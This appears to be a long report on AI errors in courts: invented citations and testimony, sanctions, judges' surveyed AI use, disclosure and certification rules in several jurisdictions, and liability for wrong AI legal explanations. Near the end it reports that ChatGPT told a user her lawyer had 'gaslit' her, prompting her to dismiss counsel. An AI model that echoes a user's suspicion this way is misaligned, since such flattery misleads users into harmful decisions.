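This case shows that a model can make factual errors even when users follow the common advice to give it the source documents instead of relying on what it has learned. Aarons provided the trial materials, and the summary still included people who had never testified. A legal database would not have exposed the error, because testimony can be checked only against the trial record. An appeal court has that record, but a lawyer who asks AI for a summary usually wants to avoid reading all of it, and a busy judge might too.

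### A Mississippi case with errors on both sides

Opposing lawyers often caught the errors in judges' rulings, but in one Mississippi case both sides had cited nonexistent cases. The judge removed lawyers from the case after learning that both sides had used AI to argue it, according to *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* (Amir, 2026).

A lawyer who doesn't check their own citations is unlikely to check the other side's, and one who has relied on AI may be reluctant to accuse an opponent of doing so. As more lawyers use AI, the chance that both sides use it rises faster than AI use. If each side independently files unchecked AI text in 5% of cases, both do so in one case in 400. Doubling the rate to 10% quadruples that to one case in 100. In those cases, only the judge or the judge's staff are left to find the errors.

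### Penalties for false filings

Courts have responded to similar errors in very different ways. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries for American lawyers, or about one in five. In 158 entries the lawyer or client had to pay money, and the median amount was $3,000. The largest was $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case. These amounts include the other side's legal fees as well as fines.

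Many judges only issue a warning. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit bankruptcy case in which a brief contained what the dissenting judge called "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations". That judge wanted sanctions, but the majority just reminded the lawyer to take care.

Other judges have tried to change how people work. One ordered a Florida lawyer to tell bar associations or law students about the experience. A judge in Georgia required a lawyer to swear, with every future filing, that he had personally checked each citation and quotation. A self-represented litigant in Montana must file a paper copy of every authority he cites.

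A lawyer's conduct after the court discovers an error often matters more than the error itself. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit listed 16 invented quotations and five other misrepresentations in a brief by Heather Hersh. She first replied that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The court fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. In Colorado, a lawyer discovered his false citations before a hearing, said nothing and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days. In *Couvrette*, lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supported, and the court called this a cover-up.

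Judges are usually gentler with people who have no lawyer. Of the 60 self-represented litigants in the January and May lists, 29 received a warning or admonishment and only five had to pay money. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) describes the same approach in New York's state courts. This leniency seems right because someone like Ms Reed has no professional training and may not have access to a legal database. But she can still lose her case because of the error, which may be far worse for her than a fine.

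### Whether the penalties deter anyone

Some lawyers cite invented cases again even after a court has warned them. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite another invented case and then, as one justice noted, did so in the next sentence. A federal court had already found that Hersh acted recklessly in an earlier case, but had not fined her because it trusted that she had learned from the experience. Liu and colleagues note that some courts have raised their penalties because lighter ones had not worked.

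These examples show that penalties sometimes fail to deter lawyers, but not how often, because news stories rarely cover lawyers who are fined and then check every citation. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who were involved in more than one of her cases, one of them in four cases within 30 days. Some of these may not be failures of deterrence, because a lawyer could have filed several faulty briefs before any court objected to the first.

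The overall count is also a poor test of whether the penalties work. Entries for American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. But AI use was also growing, so there might have been many more entries without the penalties.

Fines of this size may not deter lawyers much by themselves. Suppose courts notice one in ten filings that contain a false citation, and fine the lawyer $3,000 in a quarter of those cases. The average fine per faulty filing is then $75, probably less than it would cost a lawyer to check a long brief. A public reprimand or the loss of a licence is a much stronger deterrent, but only for lawyers who think it could happen to them.

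Experiments outside law suggest that warnings, rewards and feedback have limited effects. Scientific American describes a Boston University study in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources badly and has trouble with complex mathematics. The students checked its summaries more often, but the warning made no significant difference to how often they checked the mathematics. Some said they trusted AI with mathematics, and others said they were short of time. In an experiment at the University of Pennsylvania, cash rewards and immediate feedback made people less likely to accept faulty AI answers, but did not stop them. Lawyers are often short of time too, and they get feedback from courts weeks or months after they file.

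### What federal judges say about their own use

Filings show only the errors that courts have noticed, so researchers at Northwestern University asked judges about their own use of AI. In December 2025 they invited 502 randomly chosen federal judges to take a survey, and 112 responded. LawNext reports that 61.6% of the respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work. Most of these users did so only occasionally. Of all respondents, 5.4% used AI daily and another 17% used it weekly.

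Judges most often said they used AI for legal research (30%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Only 1.8% said they used it to draft documents filed in a case, such as orders and opinions, and 2.7% to edit them. Another 4.5% said they used it to "inform decisions", and 1.8% to "make decisions".

The 1.8% represents two judges, so the true share among judges like those who answered could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 6.4%. Of the 1,738 judges from whom the sample was drawn, about 110 would be drafting with AI at 6.4%, compared with about 30 at 1.8%.

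The low response rate is a larger problem. The published margin of error, about nine percentage points, accounts only for chance and assumes that the judges who replied resemble those who did not. Of the 502 judges invited, about 69 said they used AI. The true share would be 14% if none of the judges who did not reply used it, and 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but judges with strong opinions about AI may have been more inclined to reply, and it is hard to know whether this was truer of enthusiasts or critics.

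The answers also depended on how the question was worded. When the survey listed particular tools, 38.4% of judges said they never used any of them at work, but when asked what they used AI for, 50.9% said they didn't use it in their work. Apparently, some judges who occasionally try a tool don't think of themselves as using AI.

Judges had reasons to be careful about what they admitted. Wingate and Neals had explained the AI errors in their rulings only two months earlier, and one judge in the survey wrote that they would seriously consider resigning if they published an opinion with hallucinated citations. The researchers tried to protect confidentiality by removing identifying details before anyone outside the Northwestern team saw individual answers, which mattered because one co-author was a federal judge. They acknowledge that judges might still have understated their AI use, or overstated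 it to seem up to date.

Even an honest judge may not know how staff use AI. The judges reported more legal research with AI by their staff (39.8%) than by themselves, and one was unsure whether staff used AI at all. Another described a clerk who, out of curiosity, asked AI to write a memo on a question she had already researched. She noticed that ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake because she knew the research, but most people don't do the research themselves before using AI.

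About 20% of the judges formally prohibited AI in their chambers, and 24% had no official policy. A ban may mainly make staff less willing to tell the judge when they use AI. Neals had a ban in place when his intern used ChatGPT, and if he had completed a survey the month before, he would presumably have reported no AI use in his chambers.

Usage logs would avoid some of these problems, as they did in Pakistan. There, about a fifth of judges' prompts to JudgeGPT asked it to do the core of their job. American judges may well use AI differently, but no comparable logs from American courts are public. The estimate that few federal judges draft with AI therefore depends on what 112 of them were willing to report.

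## Professional duties and court rules on AI-written reasoning

Lawyers and judges were already responsible for what they signed before chatbots existed, and most of the rules on AI apply those duties to its use. The rules mainly concern whether the law in a document is real and correctly stated, and very few concern whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision.

### Lawyers' duties in the United States

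In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how its model rules of conduct apply to generative AI. Most states have adopted those rules in some form. Under the duty of competence, lawyers must reasonably understand what a particular tool can and cannot do, though they needn't be experts. Under the duty of candour, they must correct any false statement of law they have made to a court. Managers must set policies on AI use and train their staff to follow them. The opinion is advisory, and each state enforces its own rules.

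In the ABA's view, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who wants summaries of many contracts may test the tool on a sample first and then rely on its summaries of the rest. But if the lawyer checks 50 summaries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 6%, since a tool with that error rate would produce 50 correct summaries roughly one time in 20. Sampling also suits contract summaries better than citations, because a single invented case can discredit a whole brief.

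Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a federal civil case, including a person without a lawyer, represents that it has no improper purpose and is supported by existing law or at least a non-frivolous argument (Administrative Office of the United States Courts, 2025). The signer represents this only to the best of their knowledge, after an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake after proper research does not breach the rule. In *Mata v. Avianca*, LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cases it cited, so he had not made a reasonable inquiry.

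Rule 11 concerns legal claims and does not mention citations. The court in *Mata* dealt with that by holding that a fake opinion is not existing law. That reasoning is weaker when an invented case supports a correct claim, because real law also supports the claim. A barrister in London made much the same point in her defence in 2025.

### *Ayinde v Haringey*

The High Court's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) is the main English ruling on lawyers' use of AI. Frederick Ayinde wanted a London council to house him while it reviewed its decision that he was not a priority. His barrister, Sarah Forey, cited five cases that did not exist, one of which had the citation number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that section 188(3) of the *Housing Act 1996* "requires" a council to provide housing during a review, but the section uses the word "may". The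 council's solicitor spotted both the fabricated cases and the misstatement of the law.

The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them in professional work, including advice to clients and arguments in court. Those sources include the National Archives' free database of judgments.

The duty to check AI research also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's, just as they answer for a trainee's work. The law centre that instructed Forey did not routinely check barristers' citations. Its solicitor had not considered that a barrister might cite cases that did not exist, and he has since told his colleagues to check every citation. The court added that the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to make sure their lawyers understand these duties, and that it will ask in future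 cases whether they did.

Forey argued that her legal principles were sound and that real cases supported them. She compared the false citations to a wrong label on a tin with the right product inside. The court said this "entirely misses the point". It did not elaborate, but readers use citations to check whether a principle is sound. Forey had also misstated section 188(3), so her principles were not all sound.

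The High Court of Andhra Pradesh accepted something close to Forey's argument when it let the Vijayawada ruling stand even though it cited four invented judgments. The High Court was reviewing a judge's decision, so it could at least check whether the result was right. But a lawyer has to meet the duty not to mislead the court before anyone knows whether the argument is correct, so the duty can't depend on whether it is.

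### Certifying that authorities exist

In case No. SC2026-0673, decided on 28 May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court (2026) amended the state's court rule on what a signature means. Since 15 June, anyone who signs a filing in the state's courts, including people without lawyers, has represented that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule doesn't mention AI, so it also covers cases that people invent without using it.

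The new clause adds something to the rule, although a columnist in the NY Daily Record (2026) found it surreal to see on paper and asked whether it shouldn't go without saying. Under an older clause, signers represent that there are good grounds for the document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause has no such qualification. Read literally, it means that a signer who honestly believed a fake case was real has still made a false representation, however careful the search. Judges must hear the signer first and keep their discretion over penalties, so they can be lenient with an honest mistake.

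The clause is less clear about misstated authority. "Accurately cited" might mean only that the case's name and number are right, or also that the case supports the claim. Steven Howe's brief in *United States v. Farris* cited a real case for the opposite of what that case held. Under the narrow reading, such a brief would comply with the Florida clause, though the lawyer would still have breached other duties. The court did not define the phrase, so judges will have to decide what it covers.

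Other courts word their rules differently. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a consultation by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, describes several of these rules. The council published its final recommendations in October, as reported in Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026).

| Court | Must a filer disclose AI use in legal argument? | What the filer confirms about authorities |
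|---|---|---|
| Northern District of Texas | Yes, on the first page of the brief | What Rule 11 already requires |
| Judge José Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania | Yes, naming the tool and the passages it generated | Every citation to the law or the record is accurate |
| Supreme Court of New South Wales | In effect, because AI use triggers the confirmation | They exist, are accurate and are relevant |
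| Florida state courts | No, and lower courts may not require it | They exist and are "accurately cited" |
| England and Wales (proposed) | No, if a named lawyer takes responsibility | Nothing new; a practice direction would restate existing duties |

Arteaga's order is the only one in the table that expressly covers citations to the record, meaning the evidence and other documents in the case, so it would apply to invented testimony like that in the New Mexico murder appeal. Florida's new clause covers only legal authorities. A brief with invented witnesses would have to be challenged there under the older requirement of good grounds.

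The English proposal would not yet apply to people without lawyers. The council's working group had no mandate to cover them, but it recommended that the council urgently consider guidance for them. Florida already holds them to the same representation as lawyers. Ms Reed, the invented debtor, could check a case name in a free database, so it is fairly reasonable to ask her to confirm that her cases exist. Confirming what they decided would be much harder for her, because reading a judgment is what she needed help with.

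### What American judges may do

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance to its judges and staff on 31 July 2025, eight days after Wingate and Neals withdrew their faulty rulings. The judiciary has not published the text, but the Administrative Office described it in its letter to the Senate. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases, and recommends "extreme caution" when using AI on new legal questions. It also says that people who use AI should independently verify everything it produces and consider whether to disclose the use, and to whom.

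These are recommendations, and they do not settle how much of an opinion AI may write. A judge could decide a case, have a model draft the reasons, verify the draft and not disclose the model's use without clearly departing from any of them. Permanent rules are still some way off. In September 2026 Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the judiciary's AI task force, said that further guidance might follow within the next year, according to a Reuters report relayed by InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026).

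State courts make their own arrangements. The National Center for State Courts, which advises them, encourages judges to match their precautions to the risk of the task. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes interviews that the center and the Thomson Reuters Institute conducted in partnership with judges who were early adopters. The judges mainly used AI for "lower-risk" tasks such as planning training events and transcribing meeting notes. Some had also tried using it to summarise documents or draft opinions, but they had it draft opinions only after deciding the case themselves.

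California's model policy of February 2025 is stricter about disclosure than the federal guidance. According to the California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025), written work that a court provides to the public needs a disclosure or watermark if a substantial portion is AI-generated. Users must review and correct the output, and whoever uses or authorises the material is responsible for it. Tying disclosure to how much of the final text AI wrote is workable, but it could miss a short passage containing the reasoning that decides a case and cover a long one that only recounts the procedural history.

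### What judges in England and Wales may do

Under guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, judges in England and Wales are personally responsible for what appears in their name and must always read the underlying documents. The guidance does not recommend AI for legal analysis, or for legal research that a judge cannot verify independently. Judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, so they need not disclose AI use either.

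The October 2025 version of that guidance is still current. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued on 9 October 2026, calls it the latest update and adds rules on how the courts adopt AI tools. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, the statement prohibits AI from deciding outcomes or replacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve any AI-generated material used in judicial work.

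The English rule goes further than the American guidance. As the Administrative Office describes it, whoever uses the tool verifies its output, and that person may be a clerk. In England a clerk may check the material, but the judge must verify it too. Either rule would have forbidden what happened in Wingate's chambers, where nobody verified the draft before it appeared. The English rule also makes it harder for a judge to rely on a clerk's assurance that the citations are fine, though experiments have not yet shown how many errors judges catch in such drafts.

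Only approved tools may be used for judicial work in England, with web access disabled. This protects confidential papers, but the model cannot look up a recent ruling unless the court connects it to a legal database or supplies the judgment. The judiciary's pilots fit this limit fairly well because they have covered summaries, transcripts, redaction and chronologies, where the source material is already in the file. The pilots have also measured how much human checking the output needs.

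The judiciary's stated reason for avoiding AI legal analysis is that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That reason is now weak, since the law professors in the Stanford experiment mostly preferred AI answers to their colleagues'. A judge who finds a current model's analysis convincing may conclude that the warning is out of date, even though the analysis could still be wrong.

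### International principles

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has gone further on disclosure. In 2018 its commission on the efficiency of justice adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. Under the charter, people should be told clearly if AI has processed their case before or during the proceedings, and should be able to object so that a court hears the case directly. Judges should remain free to depart from the result a system suggests. In 2025 UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, published guidelines for courts and tribunals whose principles include explainability, auditability and human decision-making.

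Neither text binds a judge in the way that a statute does. The Council of Europe's AI convention, opened for signature in 2024, does bind states that ratify it. Where an AI system could significantly affect human rights, those states must provide enough information for people to contest decisions that the system made or substantially informed. This is more useful than bare disclosure. If Ms Reed learned only that "AI assisted the court", she would not know whether it had corrected the judge's spelling or concluded that her £20 payment restarted the six years.

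### Courts under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. The category also covers similar systems for alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical records, meet standards of accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. The people overseeing it need to be able to understand its limits and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it.

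The Act's preamble excludes purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect how a court decides individual cases, such as removing names from judgments or communication between staff. Article 6(3) adds a broader exception for a system that poses no significant risk because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, or does preparatory work for an assessment. A developer that relies on this exception must document its reasons and register the system.

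In a European version of Ms Reed's case, a tool that removes her name from the published judgment would clearly be ancillary, and one that tells the judge whether the lender sued in time would clearly be high-risk. A tool that summarises the file is harder to classify. A developer could call summarising preparatory work, but a summary that omitted the £20 payment could change the result just as a wrong legal conclusion could. The Act's test of significant risk should count against exempting such a tool, but the developer is the first to assess it.

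The chatbot that Ms Reed consults at home falls outside this category because she is not a judicial authority and the chatbot does not act for one. The same is true of a law firm's research tool. If a model gives a judge and a debtor the same explanation of the same limitation rule, the high-risk duties may therefore apply only to the judge's system. This follows from the Act's focus on public power, and it means the stricter duties do not protect the readers who are least able to check an answer.

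The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the Annex III categories. A court buying such a system should check the amended text before relying on the original date. The Act's restrictions do not govern courts in England or the United States, though a company that sells one product in several countries may design it to meet European requirements.

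### The rules and the four faults

All these sets of rules cover fabricated authority. They also mostly cover misstated authority, because a lawyer who checks a claim against the judgment, as *Ayinde* requires, should discover when the judgment does not support it. Florida's ambiguous clause is a partial exception, but lawyers there still have duties of competence and candour.

Wrong inferences are harder to regulate. English barristers may not put forward a claim that they do not consider properly arguable, and Rule 11 sets a similar minimum in US federal courts. These rules exclude hopeless arguments but leave mistaken ones for the opponent and the judge to answer. They could hardly be stricter, because in most disputes at least one side's argument turns out to be wrong. Lawyers have a stricter duty when they advise clients. For example, a competent adviser would have to tell Ms Reed that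 section 29(5) restarts the limitation period for the whole debt, not only for £20.

The rules on omission depend largely on what the lawyer knows. English solicitors must draw the court's attention to relevant cases and statutes that they are aware of and that are likely to have a material effect on the outcome. The ABA's model rules likewise require lawyers to disclose binding decisions that directly contradict their client's case, if they know of them and the other side has not cited them. A lawyer who leaves the research to AI may never learn of a decision that they would often have found by doing it themselves, and these rules would then not require them to disclose it. The duty of competence can fill that gap only if it requires some independent search. A certification that every cited authority exists does not cover authorities that were left out.

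The English requirement that judges read the underlying documents is their best protection against omissions, because they will see material that the AI may have missed. A judge who reads the lender's records will see Ms Reed's £20 payment even if an AI summary left it out. Reading the documents can't reveal a fact that neither party filed. It also takes up some of the time that the summary saved, so busy judges will be tempted to rely on the summary alone.

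### Whether the reasons must be the real ones

No rule requires lawyers to explain what led them to an argument, and none should. Everyone in court knows that an advocate argues for a client. If the argument is sound, it does not matter whether the lawyer thought of it before or after deciding which side to take.

Unlike legal argument, a statement from a witness of fact is meant to tell the court what the witness remembers. The Civil Justice Council has recommended that these witnesses declare that AI has not "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Its working group wants the evidence to be in the witness's own words. An expert would have to explain any AI use in enough detail for the other side and the court to test the evidence. These proposals come closer to requiring faithfulness than any of the rules on legal argument, because they protect the link between a statement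 and the person responsible for it.

The English position statement protects a similar link for judges by forbidding AI to displace judicial reasoning. But a judge can do the reasoning, as that rule requires, and still publish reasons that did not lead to the result. The common advice to decide first and draft with AI afterwards has the same weakness. The judge still makes the decision, but a model given only the facts and the result has to infer the grounds. Suppose a judge rules for Ms Reed's lender because of the £20 payment and asks a model for a draft. The draft might instead say that Ms Reed had acknowledged the debt in a letter, which can also restart the six years. If the judge approves the draft because the law in it is right, the parties receive a correct decision without the judge's actual reasons for it.

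A judge could largely prevent this by giving the model the grounds as well as the result, and by rejecting any reason that played no part in the decision. None of the English or American guidance described here spells this out. Some judges may already do it, since careful judges instruct clerks this way. It would not solve the older problem of judges who are unaware of what influenced them, as the federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment may have been.

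Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general requirement. If a body relies on the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision, a person significantly affected by that decision can ask the body for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That explanation would be false if it hid that the AI had proposed the result. But the article does not require anyone to test whether the system's stated reasons produced its output. A court could accurately describe how the judge used a recommendation and attach the system's explanation of it, even if that explanation did not reflect how the system produced the recommendation. The court could check this by running swap tests on the system.

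### The case for and against disclosure

Arteaga's order requires disclosure of which passages came from a chatbot. This can help a judge with an hour to check 20 citations decide where to look, and it would help the opposing lawyer too. Having to disclose AI use may also remind a lawyer to check the draft before signing it, though this effect would presumably fade once disclosure became routine.

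The argument against requiring a declaration of AI use is that the signer is responsible for the document anyway. The Civil Justice Council was not convinced that a declaration was needed as long as a named lawyer took professional responsibility for the document. It gave the example of Garfield Law, which uses AI to produce simple court documents for which regulated solicitors remain accountable. If a claim drafted there cites a false authority, the court already knows whom to ask, and the authority is false whether or not AI wrote the claim.

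A disclosure rule also has to define what counts as AI. The council would exclude spelling checks, transcription and formatting, but its working group disagreed about legal research software. The council expects lawyers to find it harder to tell when they have used AI as publishers build it into ordinary tools. Forey denied using AI tools for her research, but later said she might have taken account of AI-generated summaries in internet search results without realising what they were. The court could find that she had failed in her duties without establishing where the cases came from. Under a rule that depended on disclosure, the court would first have had to settle whether she used AI and whether she knew.

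The American federal judiciary has had similar difficulties. Its efforts to write AI rules have stalled over the burden on litigators and the problem of defining AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. In Florida, the chief justice called the lower courts' disclosure orders "reasonable and motivated by valid concerns", but replaced them because lawyers' obligations varied from court to court.

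Disclosure also works badly if careless lawyers do not disclose. Suppose that lawyers file 1,000 briefs, use AI for 400 of them, and that only those 400 can contain fabricated authorities. In this hypothetical example, careful lawyers write 300 of the 400 and always disclose, and three of their briefs contain a fabricated authority. Careless lawyers write the other 100 and disclose in only 20. Ten of their briefs contain a fabricated authority, including two of the 20 they disclosed. A judge who checks the 320 disclosed briefs will find five of the 13 faulty ones, while checking 320 at random would find about four. If everyone disclosed, the judge could find all 13 by checking 400.

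For legal argument, certification is probably the better rule. It applies to every brief, and anyone can test it by looking up the cited authorities, whereas an opponent usually cannot prove that a lawyer used AI. But a careless lawyer can sign a certificate without checking. A court could make that harder by requiring filers to attach or link to the passages they rely on. The signer would then have to open each source, and the reader could check it more quickly.

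The argument that the signer is responsible anyway is weaker for judges. A lawyer's opponent wants to find fault with the brief, and the court can punish the lawyer who filed it. A judge gives reasons after the argument is over, and the losing party may have to pay for an appeal to challenge them. Yet judges have lighter disclosure duties. The Northern District of Texas requires a lawyer to disclose the use of AI on the first page of a brief, while the judge who rules on that brief is only asked, under the federal guidance, to consider disclosing their own use.

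One reason for the difference is that judges do not normally reveal which paragraphs a clerk drafted, and they need some privacy to try out ideas that they later reject. Another is that a losing party might appeal merely because a ruling mentioned AI, even if the tool had only put dates in order. The Esquel conviction shows that the risk of reversal is real, although the appeals chamber there objected because AI had apparently done part of the reasoning.

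The Civil Justice Council's test for witness statements could also work for judgments. A judge would disclose any AI that had generated or influenced the substance of the reasons and explain how they had checked its output, but would not disclose AI used only for transcription or spelling. McNall's disclosure in *VP Evans v HMRC* came close to this.

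## Who answers for harm from a wrong explanation

In this invented example, a customer owes Mr Hale, a freelance photographer, £8,000. Their contract made the fee payable on 2 March 2020, and section 5 of the *Limitation Act 1980* gives him six years to sue, until early March 2026. The customer has never paid anything or admitted the debt in writing, so the six years have not restarted. The example has four versions, and in each Mr Hale loses his claim because of a wrong AI explanation of the deadline.

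In the judge's version, Mr Hale sues in time, in January 2026. But the judge adopts an AI draft that starts the six-year time limit when Mr Hale finished the work, in November 2019, and dismisses the claim as too late. In the other versions, Mr Hale gets a wrong answer from a solicitor who relied on a research tool, from a chatbot on a law firm's client portal, or from a public chatbot at home. The answer is that the time limit runs from his last demand for payment, in August 2021, so he waits until June 2026 to sue, and loses.

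| Who passed on or used the explanation | Who can correct the error | Who might have to pay | What Mr Hale must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | An appeal court | Almost certainly nobody | That the ruling was wrong |
| Solicitor | Nobody after early March 2026 | The solicitor's firm, through its insurer | Carelessness, and the loss of a real chance of winning |
| Client portal | Nobody after early March 2026 | The law firm | Carelessness in running the chatbot, reasonable reliance and loss |
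| Public chatbot | Nobody after early March 2026 | Possibly the provider | A duty owed to him or a breach of statute, and loss |

English courts have no general power to extend the time limit for a contract claim. Once the limit has passed, Mr Hale can recover the £8,000 from his customer only if the customer does not raise it as a defence.

### When a judge gets the deadline wrong

Mr Hale can appeal against the ruling, though he needs permission and normally has only 21 days to ask for it. He must show that the ruling was wrong, but he doesn't have to prove that AI caused the error. The appeal court can read the contract, see that payment fell due in March 2020 and restore his claim. It may also send the case to a different judge, as the Fifth Circuit did in *Fitch*. But in a small claim he would probably have to pay for any lawyer himself, even if he won.

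A litigant could not recover his money through a misconduct complaint against the judge. The body that investigates judges in England and Wales does not review their decisions, and American federal law allows a chief judge to dismiss a complaint that directly concerns the merits of a ruling. A complaint that a judge signed an AI draft without reading it has a better chance, because it concerns the judge's conduct. It could lead to a reprimand, but the ruling would stand unless a court overturned it.

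Suing the judge for damages would almost certainly fail. In the leading American case, *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), Indiana judge Harold Stump had approved a mother's petition to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing, and the girl thought surgeons were removing her appendix. She discovered the truth years later and sued him. The US Supreme Court held that he was immune, because approving the petition was a judicial act and he had not acted in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction". The same immunity would surely protect a judge who relied on a chatbot's wrong explanation of a time limit. English judges have similar protection.

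The usual justification for judicial immunity is that nearly every case has a loser, and judges could not decide freely if they feared being sued by each one. That reasoning may not extend to the company that supplied the software. In *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), the Supreme Court refused absolute immunity to a court reporter who had failed to produce a transcript, because reporters do not exercise a judge's discretion. A software supplier could be refused immunity for the same reason. But Mr Hale has no contract with the supplier, so he would have to persuade a court that the supplier owed him a duty of care even though a judge had reviewed and adopted the draft.

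### When a lawyer passes on the error

Mr Hale has a much better chance of compensation from his solicitor. To succeed in negligence, he must show that the solicitor owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent solicitor and caused him a loss. The solicitor clearly owed him a duty because he was a client, and missing a time limit is a classic example of negligence.

The loss is harder to prove, because he might not have won the original case. He first has to show that he would probably have sued in time if he had received correct advice. An English court can then value the chance he lost:

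damages = value of the claim × chance of winning × chance of collecting the money

If he had a 70% chance of winning and an 80% chance of collecting, he would receive £8,000 × 0.7 × 0.8, or £4,480. In much of the United States, he would instead have to prove that he would probably have won. Under that rule, a client whose claim had a 45% chance of succeeding would get nothing, while an English court could still award part of the claim's value.

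Blaming the software is a weak defence, because the court asks what a competent solicitor would have done with its answer. Section 5 is one sentence long, and the solicitor could have read it and the contract in minutes. In *Ayinde*, the High Court required lawyers to check AI research, which makes it even harder to argue that unchecked reliance is reasonable.

The defence is stronger if careful checking would not have exposed the error. Suppose Parliament had changed the time limit and a reputable publisher's database still showed the old one as current. A solicitor who checked the tool's answer against that database might not have been negligent, and Mr Hale would then have to pursue a publisher he had never dealt with. If the solicitor has to pay, the firm can try to recover the money from the tool's supplier, but the supplier will often have limited its liability in the contract and told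 users to verify the output.

A small business can also complain for free to the Legal Ombudsman, which covers lawyers in England and Wales and can order compensation of up to £50,000. For a claim of this size, complaining is probably more realistic than a second lawsuit.

### When no lawyer reads the answer

Unlike the solicitor's case, the client portal raises the question of whether a firm answers for a statement that no one at the firm made or read. A Canadian tribunal faced that question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not give the reduction after travel, as another page of its website explained.

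Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, an untrue statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. It held that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another, and awarded him about C$650 in damages.

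The decision does not bind other courts, including English ones, but its reasoning fits the portal well. The firm chose the chatbot and put its own name on the page, and a client has even more reason to trust a law firm's answer about a deadline than a traveller has to trust an airline's answer about fares.

Carelessness could still be hard to prove. A well-tested chatbot that errs once in 1,000 answers will sometimes give a wrong deadline, so one wrong answer does not prove that the firm was careless. Mr Hale would want the firm's test results and its records of earlier complaints. He would also need a copy of his conversation, because asking the same question again might produce a different answer.

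The firm may point to a notice telling clients to confirm every answer with a solicitor. Such a notice can defeat a claim. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the case that established English liability for careless statements, the claimant lost because the bank had disclaimed responsibility for its reference. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, however, a business can generally exclude liability for negligence that causes financial loss only if the exclusion is reasonable. A firm would find it harder to argue that clients should have checked with a solicitor if it had invited them to use a portal instead of telephoning one.

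### When the answer comes from a public chatbot

Providers of public chatbots warn users that answers may be wrong, and their terms usually limit what they will pay. In 2025, such warnings helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim in Georgia by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court thought a reasonable reader in those circumstances would not have taken the output as fact. Mr Hale's claim would be different because he believed the answer and acted on it, but a provider would argue that its warnings made his reliance unreasonable.

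Consumer protection law is more useful when a company has oversold its product. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC's final order, in 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers about the service's limits and stop making such claims without evidence. The case concerned advertising, and the FTC did not have to prove that anyone had lost a lawsuit. Such an order could deter misleading claims, but it would not compensate Mr Hale for his £8,000 loss.

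American states also restrict who may practise law. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) explains how a lawsuit in Illinois tests whether those restrictions apply to a chatbot's provider. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in 2024 and signed a release. When her lawyer told her she could not reopen the case, she allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT answered that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and tried to reopen the case herself. According to the complaint quoted in the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she filed 21 motions with ChatGPT's help, then used it to bring a new lawsuit.

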